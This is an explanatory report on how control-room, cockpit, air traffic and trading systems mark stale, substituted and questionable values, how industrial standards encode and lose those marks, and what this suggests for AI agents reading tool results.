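# Stale-data and data-quality indicators in operator displays, and what they suggest for AI agent interfaces

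## What do stale, substituted and questionable values mean?

A data-quality indicator is a sign attached to a displayed value that shows how far a reader can trust it. Control rooms, cockpits, air traffic centres, ships' bridges and trading desks all have them, because the people there act on things they cannot see directly. A grid dispatcher, for example, knows the load on a power line only from a number on a screen. That number is usually recent and correct, but it may be an hour old, a colleague may have typed it in, or the instrument measuring the load may have begun to drift. Without an indicator, the number looks the same in every case. "Quality mark" is a convenient name for all such signs, from a code in the data to a letter or colour on the screen.

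Most industries call the people who watch these screens operators, but US pipeline law calls them controllers and uses "operator" for the company. The federal rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, eCFR's *Control room management*, covers controllers who monitor and run a pipeline remotely from a control room. PHMSA (2018), the US pipeline safety agency, includes storage tanks, pumps and compressors in that job. Automated systems also read values, as when an autopilot reads airspeed or grid software reads switch positions. Here, "consumer" means any person or system that acts on a value.

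### From the tank to the screen

Pipelines, power grids and waterworks mostly rely on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which one control centre monitors equipment spread over a wide area. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, describes the usual parts of such a system. For a petrol tank, a gauge turns the height of the liquid into an electrical signal, and a field unit at the site turns the signal into a number. A server in the control centre requests that number at fixed intervals over a telephone line, radio or satellite link, stores it and sends it to the operator's screen.

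Something can go wrong at every step. The gauge can stick and keep reporting one height while the liquid rises. The field unit can fail. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2015) reported that at a terminal in Puerto Rico where a petrol tank overflowed in 2009, the card that should have sent the tank's level to the control room was out of service, so operators had to write the level down by hand every hour. The link can drop, and the server can discard a true reading. According to *How SCADA Acquires and Processes Data*, a guide to one grid-control program, the software ignores any value outside preset "reasonability" limits and keeps using the previous one. This protects the operator from nonsense values, but it would also hide a real event large enough to push the value outside the limits.

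The last step is the screen, where one window can cover another. A tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed in 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the account by the UK's safety and environment regulators (the Competent Authority), the depot's only level display could show just one tank in full at a time, and that tank's window was at or near the back of a stack that night.

Even when everything works, the number on the screen is a little old. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre might poll its field devices. The observation time is when the gauge took the reading, and the data age is the time elapsed since then. The observation time is easy to confuse with the time at which a message or picture reached the screen. The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, describes one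 case where the timestamp can mislead. When the link to a source fails, the server's timestamp records when the server last checked the link instead of when the value was last known to be true, so an operator could see a recent time next to an old number.

### Current, measured, checked

A value is stale when its source has not refreshed it within the time its use requires. No single age makes a value stale, because a minute matters little for a tank that takes hours to fill but is a long time for an aircraft on final approach. Software still has to use a fixed limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for data from electrical substations (IEC, 2020) provides an "old data" flag for a value that has not been updated for a set interval and may have changed since.

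Systems do not use these terms uniformly. In the grid-control program above, the "old" flag marks a value that the last scan failed to fetch, which is what most people mean by stale. The program's "stale" flag marks a value that keeps arriving but has not changed for some time. An unchanging value may come from a stuck gauge or from a tank that nobody is filling.

A substituted value is one that a person has entered by hand, or that a calculation has supplied, in place of the measurement. Operators enter values when an instrument is under repair, for instance. In WinCC OA, another control-room program, the substitute can come from either a dispatcher or an automatic function, according to the manual page *Quality identification*. A substituted value may well be more accurate than the reading it replaces. Grid software, for example, can replace a suspect reading with the output of a state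 estimator, which infers the condition of the whole network from many measurements at once. But a substitute can be left in place after it is needed, so the US pipeline rule requires companies to check every month for safety-related points that have held "forced or manual values" for longer than the work required.

A questionable value arrived but failed a check, so it may or may not be right. An invalid value has no defined meaning because something is seriously wrong with the source or the equipment reading it, and nobody should use it. Zepben's *Validity*, a documentation page for electricity-network software, states that the consumer is responsible for deciding whether to use a questionable value.

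Any value can be judged on whether it is current, whether anyone measured it, and whether it passed its checks, and it can meet one of these tests while failing another. When an operator walks to the tank, reads the gauge and types in the figure, the result is a substituted value that is current and probably right. A reading that passed every check on arrival can be two hours old, and a new measurement can come from a gauge that has lost its calibration. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2013) shows each value sent with separate entries for validity, time and source.

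Systems do not always show these distinctions, though. The grid-control program has a summary flag, "suspect", that covers old values, unreasonable values and values from faulty circuits. An operator who sees only this flag knows that something is wrong, but not whether to look for a newer reading or a better instrument.

### Why an old number stays on the screen

When a source stops sending data, many systems show the last usable value, meaning the last good measurement, rather than a blank display. Some industries, including power, require this instead of an error text, according to an article on Schneider Electric's community site.

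The main reason is that old information is often still useful. Some things rarely change. Berry gives the example of a switch in *Quality61850 Class does not match the definition of Quality in IEC 61850-7-2*, a change request for a grid data model. The switch's last reported position can still help software work out which parts of the network are connected, even after the reports have stopped. Other things change at a known rate, so a reader can calculate forward from the last measurement, but not from a blank. Operators also sometimes freeze a value on purpose. IEC gives the example of saving a reading before switching off the auxiliary power supply.

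The opposite choice is also defensible. AVEVA's program for storing plant data replaces every value of "bad" quality with an empty entry, so that people and other programs do not pass on a number already known to be wrong. This loses information but can hardly mislead anyone. Keeping the last usable value preserves that information, but only the mark distinguishes it from a live reading, so its safety depends on the person or program using it noticing the mark and knowing what to do about it.

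### One reading, four meanings

Suppose a petrol tank overflows at 9.0 metres and is filling at 6 centimetres a minute. The screen shows a level of 7.2 metres. If that reading is current, the remaining 1.8 metres will take 30 minutes to fill. If the reading is 40 minutes old, the tank has already been spilling for ten minutes.

| What the operator sees | What is known about the level now | What to do |
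|---|---|---|
| 7.2 m, measured seconds ago, no mark | 7.2 m, with 30 minutes to spare | Keep filling, and stop or change tanks well within the half hour |
| 7.2 m, stale, measured 40 minutes ago | At the brim, by calculation, for the past ten minutes | Stop the flow at once, then send someone to look |
| 7.2 m, entered by hand | 7.2 m when somebody read it; the figure will not move as the tank fills | Find out when and how the person got it, and count forward from then; if nobody knows, stop and take a new reading |
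| 7.2 m, questionable | Perhaps 7.2 m, perhaps not | Compare it with something independent of the gauge; stop if nothing confirms it quickly |

The hand-entered figure is the most likely to look harmless. Hourly readings, like those in Puerto Rico, would be far too infrequent here, since this tank rises 3.6 metres in an hour and has only 1.8 metres to spare.

The pumping record can serve as the independent check on the questionable figure. If filling began at 3.0 metres and has lasted 70 minutes, the level should be 7.2 metres, and the gauge is probably right. If it has lasted 90 minutes, the level should be 8.4 metres, and ten minutes remain.

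This arithmetic assumes that the operator knows the filling rate. At Buncefield, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion, and the supervisors did not know. The same proportional rise in the example would cut the 30 minutes in the first row to about 18. The reader of an old value therefore needs both its accurate age and some idea of how fast the quantity has been changing.

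A tank is also an easy case, because stopping the flow does little harm compared with a spill. A pilot who doubts the airspeed reading can't stop, and has to keep flying with whatever information is available.

### Faults that carry no mark

When a value is stale, hand-entered or questionable, the system has registered something unusual about it and marked it. These are marked faults, or at least marked doubts. An unmarked fault is a wrong value that has no quality mark or is marked good.

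A faulty value can go unflagged. Zepben calls a value good if the system has detected no abnormal condition in the source or in the equipment that reads it, so a fault that no check looks for will pass. The guide to the grid-control program goes further and tells operators that a measurement without a flag is "reliable and accurate", which no software can guarantee.

At 03:05, the level gauge on the tank at Buncefield stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August. The reading stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in, and nothing marked it as faulty. All three level alarms relied on that reading, so none of them could sound, and a separate high-level switch also failed. The tank had begun to overflow by 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded.

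In the example, this is the first row of the table where the number is wrong. The server still collects a reading at every scan, so the time is recent. The source is a real instrument, and 7.2 metres is a reasonable level. An operator couldn't detect the error from the display, only from other evidence such as the pumping record, a second gauge or someone checking the level with a torch.

Engineers can add checks to mark some faults that would otherwise go unmarked. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level readings did not fit the filling data. The grid-control program's flag for unchanging values would do something similar. But such checks are optional, and the number of faults they mark depends partly on how many alarms operators can handle. *Stale Data Detection*, a page about that flag, explains that engineers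 can switch the check off for any measurement, and that by default at most 500 measurements may raise this alarm, because more could overwhelm the operator.

The distinction also determines what can be concluded from an accident or an experiment. Someone who acts on a marked fault had the warning available but overlooked it, misunderstood it or judged it unimportant, so better symbols could help. If the fault was unmarked, the person may have used the display correctly, and better symbols would not help.

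### From operators to agents

Software has read quality marks for decades, but it follows fixed rules, such as skipping any value flagged invalid. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, has no such rule unless somebody builds one around it. An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads their results and takes further actions. A tool might be a database query, a weather service or a command to a pump, and the tool result is the text or structured data it returns. An agent planning the night's deliveries could request the tank's level and get back 7.2 metres, observed 40 minutes earlier. It might work out that the tank is overflowing, or it might schedule another delivery.

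Experience with human readers may only partly predict how agents will treat these marks. People sometimes miss a mark because they are tired or because a window is hidden behind another, but these causes have no obvious counterpart in a program that receives the mark and the number in the same few lines of text. People also miss marks because they are used to relying on a source that is nearly always right, and agents might do the same.

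## How do control systems record doubt about a value and pass it on?

A quality mark starts as a few bits sent in the same message as the value, so programs can read it before a letter or colour appears on a screen. But a value usually crosses several systems before reaching the person who needs it, and those systems use different quality codes. In an example from IEC, a measurement sent from a substation to one control centre and then to another passes through four standards, each with its own codes. IEC warns that translating between them is difficult and likely to lose information.

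### The codes, field by field

IEC 60870-5, a standard for sending measurements from remote equipment to a control centre, has the simplest set. Each measured value comes with these five bits, and several of them can be 1 at once:

- *Invalid*: nobody should use the value.
- *Not topical*: the latest update failed, or none has succeeded within a set interval. This is the nearest match to "stale".
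- *Substituted*: the value stands in for a measurement.
- *Blocked*: a local lock or an automatic function has stopped transmission, and the value remains as it was before.
- *Overflow*: the value lies outside a preset range.

Another bit marks test values, which technicians generate during maintenance. Many devices support only some of these bits, and the IEC regards only "invalid" and "overflow" as effectively mandatory for measured values. A 0 in the "substituted" bit can therefore mean either that nobody has replaced the measurement or that the device can't report substitutions.

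IEC 61850, the standard for equipment inside substations, records data quality in separate fields. The first edition of its data definitions (IEC, 2003) gave each value a validity (good, questionable or invalid), a set of eight possible reasons for doubt, and a source, either "process" for a measurement or "substituted". Two more bits mark test values and values that an operator has blocked. A device failure makes a value invalid, and old data makes it questionable. For some other reasons, such as a reference that is out of calibration, the equipment determines the validity.

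When an operator freezes a value, the IEC standard requires the equipment to set the "old data" flag as well, so a program that ignores the blocking bit still has a warning that the value may have changed. The standard is less cautious about missing information. If a device does not support the source field, the field defaults to "process", and the test bit defaults to "false", so a program cannot distinguish missing information from a report that nothing is unusual.

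The OPC standards for industrial data have an older version, classic OPC, and a newer one, OPC UA. The standard quality code in classic OPC has eight bits, according to WinCC OA's *Quality Flags*. Two bits rate the value as good, uncertain or bad, four give a sub-status with the reason, and two show whether the value is stuck at a limit. OPC UA uses the same three ratings in a longer code.

| Kind of doubt | IEC 60870-5 | IEC 61850 | Classic OPC |
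|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should use the value | Invalid | Invalid | Bad, usually with a reason such as "device failure" |
| No recent update | Not topical | Questionable, old data | Uncertain, last usable value |
| A person or program supplied it | Substituted | Source: substituted | Good, local override |
| Someone froze it | Blocked | Operator blocked, plus old data | No code of its own |
| Outside the preset range | Overflow | Invalid or questionable, out of range | Uncertain, engineering units exceeded |
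| The sensor may be inaccurate | No code | Questionable, inaccurate | Uncertain, sensor not accurate |
| A test value | Test | Test | No code |

The standards' terms match less closely than the table suggests. "Overflow" in IEC 60870-5 means that a value is outside a preset range. In IEC 61850 it means that the value is too large for the data format to hold, and a value outside a preset range is marked "out of range" instead. The meaning of "last usable value" has also changed within OPC. Under the classic specification, programs should treat such a value as stale, but the OPC Foundation rules out that use in OPC UA and expects programs to detect stale data from the timestamps.

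The numeric codes for "good" and "bad" also changed. In classic OPC, 00 means bad and 11 means good, while in OPC UA, according to the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode*, 00 means good and 10 means bad. If a programmer forgets to set the field and it stays at zero, every value is marked bad in classic OPC and good in OPC UA. Classic OPC also requires a server that has no quality information to report "good". Cognite's *Reference*, the documentation of an industrial data service, says that the service likewise treats a missing code as good. A value marked "good" may therefore have passed checks or never have been checked.

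IEC's harmonised list, in IEC 62361-2, is meant to stop this drift. It groups the codes under validity, detailed reasons, source, timestamp quality and a few additional marks, and IEC wants its other power-system standards to refer to the list instead of writing their own. The timestamp group affects every calculation of data age. If a field unit's clock runs ten minutes fast, a reading that is ten minutes old appears new, so IEC 61850 includes a flag for an unsynchronised clock. The list can't recover information that a device never sent, and older data models may have no place for some of its codes. A change request at UCAIug, a users' group for these standards, reported that one grid data model lacked the flags for inconsistent and inaccurate values.

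### What one translation loses

AVEVA's Plant SCADA is a control-room program that stores data quality in OPC form. When it receives data over IEC 60870-5, a software driver converts the quality bits. AVEVA's *Quality Mapping* (2025) lists the conversions in order of priority. If several bits are set, the driver passes on only the code for the one with the highest priority.

| Priority | IEC 60870-5 bit | OPC top word | OPC sub-status |
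|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invalid | Bad | Device failure |
| 2 | Blocked | Uncertain | Last usable value |
| 3 | Not topical | Uncertain | Last usable value |
| 4 | Substituted | Good | Local override |
| 5 | Overflow | Uncertain | Engineering units exceeded |

Suppose an operator types in a tank level of 7.2 metres while the gauge is under repair. The value is marked "good", and only the sub-status shows that it did not come from an instrument. Two of the program's functions for reading values, TagRead and TagReadEx, return the top-level status without the sub-status. A script that uses them, or an agent's tool built on such a script, would get the same "good" for a live reading and for a value typed in hours ago.

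AVEVA is following the rules, since IEC requires the validity to be good whenever "local override" is set. The rule is defensible because the substitute may be better than the reading it replaces, and a program that rejected it might have no value to use. But the substitute goes out of date as the tank fills. OPC UA has both "good, local override" and a more cautious code, "uncertain, substitute value", so one system can mark a hand-entered figure good while another marks the same figure uncertain, and both follow the standard.

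"Blocked" and "not topical" become the same code, although they call for different responses. If a colleague has blocked the value, which freezes it, the operator can ask why and have the block removed, but if the value is not topical because updates have failed, someone has to find and repair the fault.

The priority order causes a subtler loss of information. Suppose the operator means to type 7.2 but types 72 for a tank only 9 metres high. The sending equipment could flag the figure as both substituted and out of range. "Substituted" ranks higher, so the driver reports "good, local override" and drops the evidence of the typing error. If the figure is also not topical, the driver reports "uncertain, last usable value", and a reader would take the typed figure for an old measurement.

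The driver receives the full set of bits. AVEVA's *Quality Descriptors* (2025) describes a 16-bit word with a separate place for each of them, including one that shows whether the timestamp came from the receiving computer instead of the field unit. Information is lost when the driver has to fit them into an OPC code, which has room for only one reason.

Other translations have similar problems. Elipse, another maker of control software, also ranks the bits, but its driver numbers some sub-statuses differently. Classic OPC uses 6 for "local override", while this driver uses 1 for that and 6 for "local timestamp". Elipse's *Information on Quality* describes a driver that passes values on in DNP3, another protocol for remote equipment. That driver reduces the whole OPC code to one bit, which is 1 for every kind of "good" and 0 for everything else. The receiver can't tell from this bit whether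 a value was measured or entered by hand, or whether it is slightly old or came from a broken sensor.

Converting from classic OPC to OPC UA can also make a usable value unusable. Classic OPC has a code for a value whose link has failed but whose last reading is still available. The code is classed as "bad", but it is the only bad code whose value a program may assume is usable. The OPC Foundation's *Quality* describes conversion software that maps both this code and "out of service" to the same "bad" OPC UA code, and OPC UA forbids programs from using any bad result. For the equivalent code from field equipment, the OPC Foundation instead prescribes an "uncertain" code that preserves the last reading.

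### What happens in a calculation

Many numbers on a control-room screen are totals or averages, and each result needs its own quality mark. Suppose the petrol tank from the earlier example, which overflows at 9.0 metres and fills at 6 centimetres a minute, has three gauges. Two show the true level, 8.4 metres. The third gauge's link failed 20 minutes ago, so it still shows 7.2 metres and carries a stale mark, which counts as "uncertain". The average of all three is 8.0 metres. At that level, the tank would take almost 17 minutes to overflow, but it will actually overflow in 10.

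Suppose a system averages three gauge readings, two marked good and one marked uncertain because it is stale. Under a worst-input rule, the average takes the worst mark of any input, so it is marked uncertain. The OPC Foundation's *WorstQuality* function ranks bad as worse than uncertain and uncertain as worse than good, regardless of the reasons for the marks. Under a majority rule, the average is marked good because two of the three inputs are. Neither rule changes the number itself. Engineers also have to decide whether to include the stale reading, and the OPC Foundation's *Average* function leaves it out by averaging only the good values. Both OPC functions apply to one measurement over a period of time, but the same arithmetic works for three gauges at one moment.

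| | Worst-input rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stale reading included | 8.0 m, uncertain | 8.0 m, good |
| Stale reading left out | 8.4 m, uncertain | 8.4 m, good |

The software should not mark 8.0 metres as good, because the number is wrong and the mark removes the warning. A majority rule is safe only if the software also drops the minority readings.

The worst-input rule never hides a marked fault, but it produces a lot of warnings. If the third gauge is out of service for a week, the average is marked uncertain all week, even though the two good gauges agree. Totals with more inputs carry warnings more often. If each of 100 inputs is doubtful 1% of the time, independently of the others, the total will carry a warning about 63% of the time. An operator has little reason to investigate a warning that appears so often.

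People then look for ways to remove the mark. In *Should IsQualityGood propagate the Quality of the tag?*, a question on a software company's support site, a user wanted to add up two flow meters and count a meter as zero if its reading was bad. The total was still marked bad, which made its line on the trend chart pale, and colleagues were asking why. A reply suggested a formula that should give a total marked good. This would fix the chart, but the total would look complete even when one of the two flows was missing.

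The majority rule avoids needless warnings, but it hides how much of the system has failed. With the stale gauge left out, the tank's average is 8.4 metres and is marked good, but the result doesn't show that only two gauges are left. Suppose one of those two sticks at 8.4 metres and its reading is still marked good. Ten minutes later the petrol has reached the brim at 9.0 metres, but the average is 8.7 and the display suggests that five minutes remain. If all three links were working, a comparison would have shown one gauge disagreeing with the other two, but with only two it can't show which gauge is wrong.

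OPC UA lets engineers choose something in between. In the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode calculation*, the result is bad if the share of bad data reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it is good if the share of good data reaches another threshold, and uncertain if it doesn't. A separate setting determines whether uncertain data counts as bad. If it does, the data from the three gauges is 67% good and 33% bad. With both thresholds at 50%, the average is good, as under the majority rule. Raising the threshold for good to 100% makes it uncertain. If uncertain data counts as good, all the data is good, so the average is good whatever the thresholds are. These rules are easy to get wrong, and IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) clarified how to use the percentages and corrected some of the published status codes.

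None of these rules flags a hand-entered value. If an operator had entered the third figure of 7.2 metres 20 minutes ago, its status would be "good, local override". The average would be 8.0 metres and would be marked good even under the worst-input rule, because that rule uses only the top word of each input's status.

### How software looks for a stuck value

None of the codes helps if a gauge sticks and its reading stays marked good. Some systems look for this fault by checking whether a value changes as much as it should. In the grid-control program whose "stale" flag marks unchanging values, engineers choose a minimum change and a period for each measurement. As *Stale Data Detection* explains, the software stores the value and the time whenever the reading changes by more than the minimum. If the reading doesn't change by that much again within the period, the software flags it as stale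 and switches to another source for the same measurement if a good one is available.

Zeros are exempt because a zero reading is not normally expected to fluctuate. The power on a disconnected line, for instance, stays at zero. Since real instruments rarely show exactly zero, engineers can extend the exemption to a small band around it.

Suppose the check on the petrol tank's gauge requires the reading to change by at least 10 centimetres every five minutes. The level rises 30 centimetres in that time while the tank fills, so a working gauge passes. If the gauge sticks at 7.2 metres, the flag appears within about five minutes. The real level is then no more than 7.5 metres, which leaves at least 25 minutes to stop the flow. At Buncefield, the tank was overflowing by about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, so even a much slower check could have helped.

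The same settings would miss a gauge that fails to zero. Suppose its reading drops to 0.0 metres while the tank holds 7.2. The zero arrives on time, lies within the normal range and is marked good. It never changes, but the software exempts zeros from its check for unchanging values, so it raises no flag. An operator looking for an empty tank might send a full delivery there, and the tank would overflow after 30 minutes. A separate check for sudden jumps could catch the initial drop, but someone would have to set it up.

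The software can flag a gauge that is accurate. If filling stops and the tank stands untouched overnight, the level moves by less than 10 centimetres, and the software flags the gauge within five minutes. At a depot where most tanks are idle, most of the gauges would carry the flag. Engineers could lengthen the period to 12 hours, but then a gauge that stuck during filling would carry no flag until long after the spill. No single pair of settings suits both a filling tank and an idle one. The later Buncefield systems avoided this problem by comparing the level with the filling data to take into account whether the level should be moving.

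The guide tells engineers to expect some trial and error, and warns that poor settings can mark good measurements as "suspect". Problems with one data partner could set off tens of thousands of alarms at once, so the guide recommends one alarm per substation, which sounds when the number of unchanging values there rises above zero. Operators can turn this alarm off during repairs, but this also silences the alarms for individual measurements at that substation, including any that stop changing while it is off.

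The check also skips every value that an operator or a calculation has replaced. This makes sense, because nobody expects a typed-in number to fluctuate, but it means the check will never flag one that someone has forgotten to remove.

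## How do displays show that doubt to an operator?

A quality code helps operators only if they notice and understand it on the screen. Designers can change a value's colour, put a letter next to it, grey it out, remove it, show its age or sound an alarm. Regulators and industry bodies in most fields want some such sign but rarely specify which one. Nuclear power has some of the most detailed advice.

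### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* lists what the agency's reviewers look for in a control room. Its third revision appeared in 2020. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and reviewers can accept a design that departs from them.

The NRC recommends that software check data in real time and that the screen show the result. It suggests the labels "valid", "invalid" and "unvalidated", or a numerical estimate. An invalid value has failed a check. An unvalidated value has not been checked, for example because the second sensor needed for a comparison is out of service. Many systems have no equivalent of "unvalidated", and some, like classic OPC, report unchecked values as "good". The NRC wants operators to see the difference because a trained person may still find unvalidated data useful.

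Some of the recommended checks can catch faults that no single instrument would reveal. Reactor power, for instance, is roughly proportional to the coolant flow multiplied by the coolant's temperature rise across the core. If the power and temperature rise hold steady while the flow reading falls by a fifth, at least one of the three readings must be wrong. This check can expose a stuck instrument whose reading would otherwise look good, as the pumping record could for the petrol tank. It doesn't identify which reading is wrong, so the NRC also wants operators to be able to see the individual sensor readings, perhaps on a separate page, and trace the problem.

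The screen should also help operators tell where a figure came from. The NRC distinguishes four sources:

- *User entered*: a person typed it in.
- *Directly sensed*: an instrument measured it.
- *Derived*: an instrument could have measured it, but software worked it out from other measurements, such as the flow into a tank from the change in its level.
- *Synthetic*: no instrument could measure it, such as the overall status of a safety function.

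One bad sensor can distort every figure calculated from it. If operators can see that a figure is derived or synthetic, they know to look at its inputs.

When an instrument fails, the NRC wants the display to show directly that the reading is invalid. On a dial, the needle can move off the scale. Many industrial instruments send a current of 4 milliamps for a reading of zero. A broken wire carries no current, so the needle drops below zero. The tank gauge that read 0.0 metres when it failed had no such protection, because 0.0 metres was also a possible level.

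How often a value is expected to update affects how operators judge its age. The NRC advises against changing a number more than once a second if operators have to read it reliably. If they only need a rough value or a sense of how fast it is changing, a real-time display should update it two to five times a second. Sampling rates vary much more. Operators need coolant pressure at intervals of seconds, but the system can sample some radiation levels every 30 seconds, every minute or even every several minutes. A two-minute-old reading can therefore be normal for radiation but alarming for coolant pressure, so a single age limit for the whole screen would be wrong for one of them.

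Where a task depends on how current the information is, the NRC recommends showing the time. If someone has frozen a display to read it, the screen should show an obvious reminder, such as a flashing message. The NRC also suggests a running clock as a sign that the display is working. But the clock shows only that the display computer is running, and it could keep running after new data has stopped arriving.

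It is hard to tell from the guidelines how much of this advice rests on experiments. Each guideline has a code for its source document, and a few include measurements, such as that reading a long text on a screen may be 20–30% slower than reading it on paper. The data-quality guidelines include none. The recommendation to show a quality indicator goes back to criteria that the NRC issued in 1981. Many of the others come from a later study, for which the NRC reviewed existing standards, experiments, plant experience and equipment failures, and then had the results peer reviewed. Experiments therefore contributed, but the guidelines cite none showing that operators catch more bad readings when a value is labeled "unvalidated". The NRC's own experiment on degraded displays came later, in 2025.

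### Pipelines and power grids

Pipeline companies have more freedom. The American Petroleum Institute's (API's) recommended practice, *Pipeline SCADA Displays* (2022), covers colours, fonts, symbols, navigation and data entry. It describes what the industry considers good practice, but companies need not copy its examples. API accepts that some control centres run several SCADA systems, some of which lack the tools to follow its advice. A controller in such a centre might have to learn two signs for the same fault. Federal rules still require companies to follow an edition of API's practice when they add or replace a SCADA system, unless they can show that a provision is impractical.

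In a pipeline trade article, *Five Practical Elements Of Effective SCADA Graphics*, Roessler and Garrison (2013) write that inaccurate values are among the most frustrating problems for controllers because such values undermine the credibility of everything else on the screen. They recommend clearly flagging any instrument that is out of service, even briefly, since nobody should have to work this out during an emergency. Their advice draws on their experience in alarm management and display design, and the article reports no experiment.

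Their advice on colour makes it harder to choose a quality mark. They reserve red for urgent alarms, yellow for high-priority alarms and cyan for low-priority ones, and recommend grey and muted colours for everything else. A stale value in bright yellow would look like an alarm, while one in grey might look unimportant. Neither colour fits every case, because stale data often needs no immediate action, but a stale level reading from a nearly full tank does.

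Companies that run power grids must show data quality to their operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for companies that run the high-voltage network. The December 2015 draft of NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1) required each transmission operator to have a procedure that included criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, "provisions to indicate the quality of Real-time data to the System Operator", and actions to resolve problems. The standard took effect in the United States in 2018, and the version that NERC lists for British Columbia has been mandatory since 1 October 2020.

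The wording doesn't specify what form the indication must take, so one company could use letters and another colours, and each could decide when data counts as old. That flexibility makes sense because control systems differ, but a company could comply by using a mark that its operators seldom notice.

The grid standards also cover alarms. The US energy regulator, FERC, describes a requirement to notify operators when their real-time monitoring alarms fail. Operators normally take the absence of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong, but a failed alarm system also produces no alarms. NERC's companion standard for reliability coordinators, who oversee wider areas of the grid, requires a separate monitor that watches the alarm process and notifies operators if it fails, so they can tell whether to trust the absence of alarms.

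### Predicted tracks in air traffic control

An air traffic controller's screen shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label. Software joins successive radar positions into a track. When the radar misses an aircraft, many systems keep its symbol moving at its last known speed and direction, which engineers call coasting. Navtech Radar's *Coasting Tracks* explains that the company's tracking software reports predicted positions until the radar finds the target again. Engineers can allow longer coasting in areas where the radar has a poor view.

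A pipeline screen keeps showing the last usable tank level, 7.2 metres, whereas an air traffic display keeps moving an aircraft's symbol on from its last usable position. Moving the symbol is usually more accurate than freezing it. An airliner flying at 840 kilometres an hour covers 7 kilometres in 30 seconds, so a frozen symbol would be that far behind. A coasting symbol would be in about the right place, provided that the aircraft had kept its course and speed.

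If the aircraft turned by 30 degrees just as the radar lost it, the coasting symbol would be about 3.6 kilometres off after 30 seconds and 36 kilometres off after five minutes. Controllers of high-altitude traffic commonly keep aircraft at the same level at least 9 kilometres apart, so the first error would be less than half that distance and the second about four times it. A frozen symbol looks odd on a screen full of moving aircraft, but a coasting symbol looks live unless the display changes its appearance.

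Time limits on coasting vary between systems. According to Bolt Flight's *Lost Track Tool*, a blog post on air traffic software, coasting typically lasts three missed updates, or about 15 to 30 seconds. The system then alerts the controller and shows at least the aircraft's call sign and last known position, sometimes with its last altitude and the time when contact was lost. The manual for POSCON, an online flight-simulation network, gives a five-minute limit in its simulation of the US system for high-altitude traffic. A hobby simulator is weak evidence of the real system's limit, but it shows how long a predicted position could stay on screen before the symbol disappears.

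Displays usually show doubt by changing the symbol's shape. In vatSys, a simulation of the Australian system, the shape shows where the position came from, so the controller can tell a measured position from a predicted one without reading any text. A position extrapolated from earlier radar data has its own symbol. The program uses radar if it can, then the position that the aircraft broadcasts, and finally a position predicted from the flight plan.

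In its procedures for air traffic management, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recommends distinct symbols for predicted positions. It requires displays to show when surveillance data is so poor that controllers have to limit their services, and it requires controllers to limit those services once position data falls below a quality level set by the national authority. Most display rules in other fields only require informing the operator, but the limit on services also changes what the operator may do when data is poor.

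ICAO's procedures also guard against altitudes that are wrong but unmarked. At first contact with an aircraft, or as soon as possible afterwards, the controller compares the altitude on the screen with the one the pilot reports by radio. The two must agree to within 60 metres in airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing, and usually within 90 metres elsewhere. If they still disagree after the pilot has checked the pressure setting, the controller can ask the pilot to stop sending altitude data, provided that this doesn't also remove the aircraft's position and identity from the screen. Alternatively, the controller can keep the data and, with authorisation, replace the displayed altitude with the pilot's figure, which makes it a substituted value. The comparison can catch errors in the transmitted data, but it could miss a blocked pressure port that causes the same error in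 the altimeter reading and the transmitted altitude.

### Trading terminals

A trader's screen has to distinguish a failed data feed from a quiet market. If nobody has traded a share for ten minutes, its last price is ten minutes old but still correct. The price's age alone therefore doesn't show whether the feed has failed, just as an unchanging level doesn't show whether a tank gauge has stuck.

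The London Stock Exchange Group's market-data systems give each item, such as the price record of one share, a data state. "OK" means the data is current, however long ago the price changed. "Suspect" means some or all of the data may be out of date, or the system cannot confirm that it is current, for instance because a connection has failed. A separate state shows whether the stream of updates is open or closed. An item can be both open and suspect, in which case the terminal may keep showing the last price until the feed recovers.

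"Suspect" is much narrower here than in the grid-control program: a trader's suspect price was probably right when it arrived.

Financial exchanges charge for live prices, but they often charge websites less to show prices about 15 minutes late if the page labels them as delayed. A single label gives the minimum age of every price on the page, so it takes up little space. It doesn't show whether the delayed feed has stopped, because a page that froze at noon could carry the same label all afternoon.

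The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 603(c) requires anyone who shows share quotes or trades where a customer can act on them to also provide a consolidated display, with the best prices from across the exchanges and the latest trade. This protects investors from seeing only one exchange's prices. The rule doesn't prescribe a symbol for a price whose feed has failed, so vendors and brokers make that choice.

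### What each sign costs

The signs used in these fields differ in how much they reveal and how much space they need.

| Sign | What the reader learns | Extra space | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The value belongs to some category | None | Alarms already use the most visible colours |
| Letter code | The kind of doubt, if the reader knows the letter | About two characters | Easy to overlook, and people have to learn it |
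| Greying | The value deserves less trust or attention | None | Gives no reason and makes the number harder to read |
| Blanking | There is no usable value | None | Removes a reading that could still help |
| Age counter | How old the value is | About seven characters | Shows nothing about accuracy |
| Symbol shape | Where the value came from | None, if it replaces another symbol | Works only for items that have a symbol |
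| Sound | Something has just changed | None | Interrupts people and rarely identifies the value |

The extra characters add up on a crowded screen. The NRC advises that displays made up mostly of text and numbers should generally fill no more than 25% of the screen. A screen with 80 columns and 50 rows holds 4,000 characters, so the limit is about 1,000. If each tank has a five-character name and a five-character reading, such as "7.2 m", the screen can show 100 tanks. Adding a space and a letter to each reduces this to 83, and adding a space and an age instead, such as "40 min", reduces it to 58.

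A designer could show a value's age only when that age passes its limit. This would reduce clutter in normal operation and make any age counter that appeared stand out. But operators would have to trust that a value without a counter is current, and if the software that measures data age failed, every value would look current.

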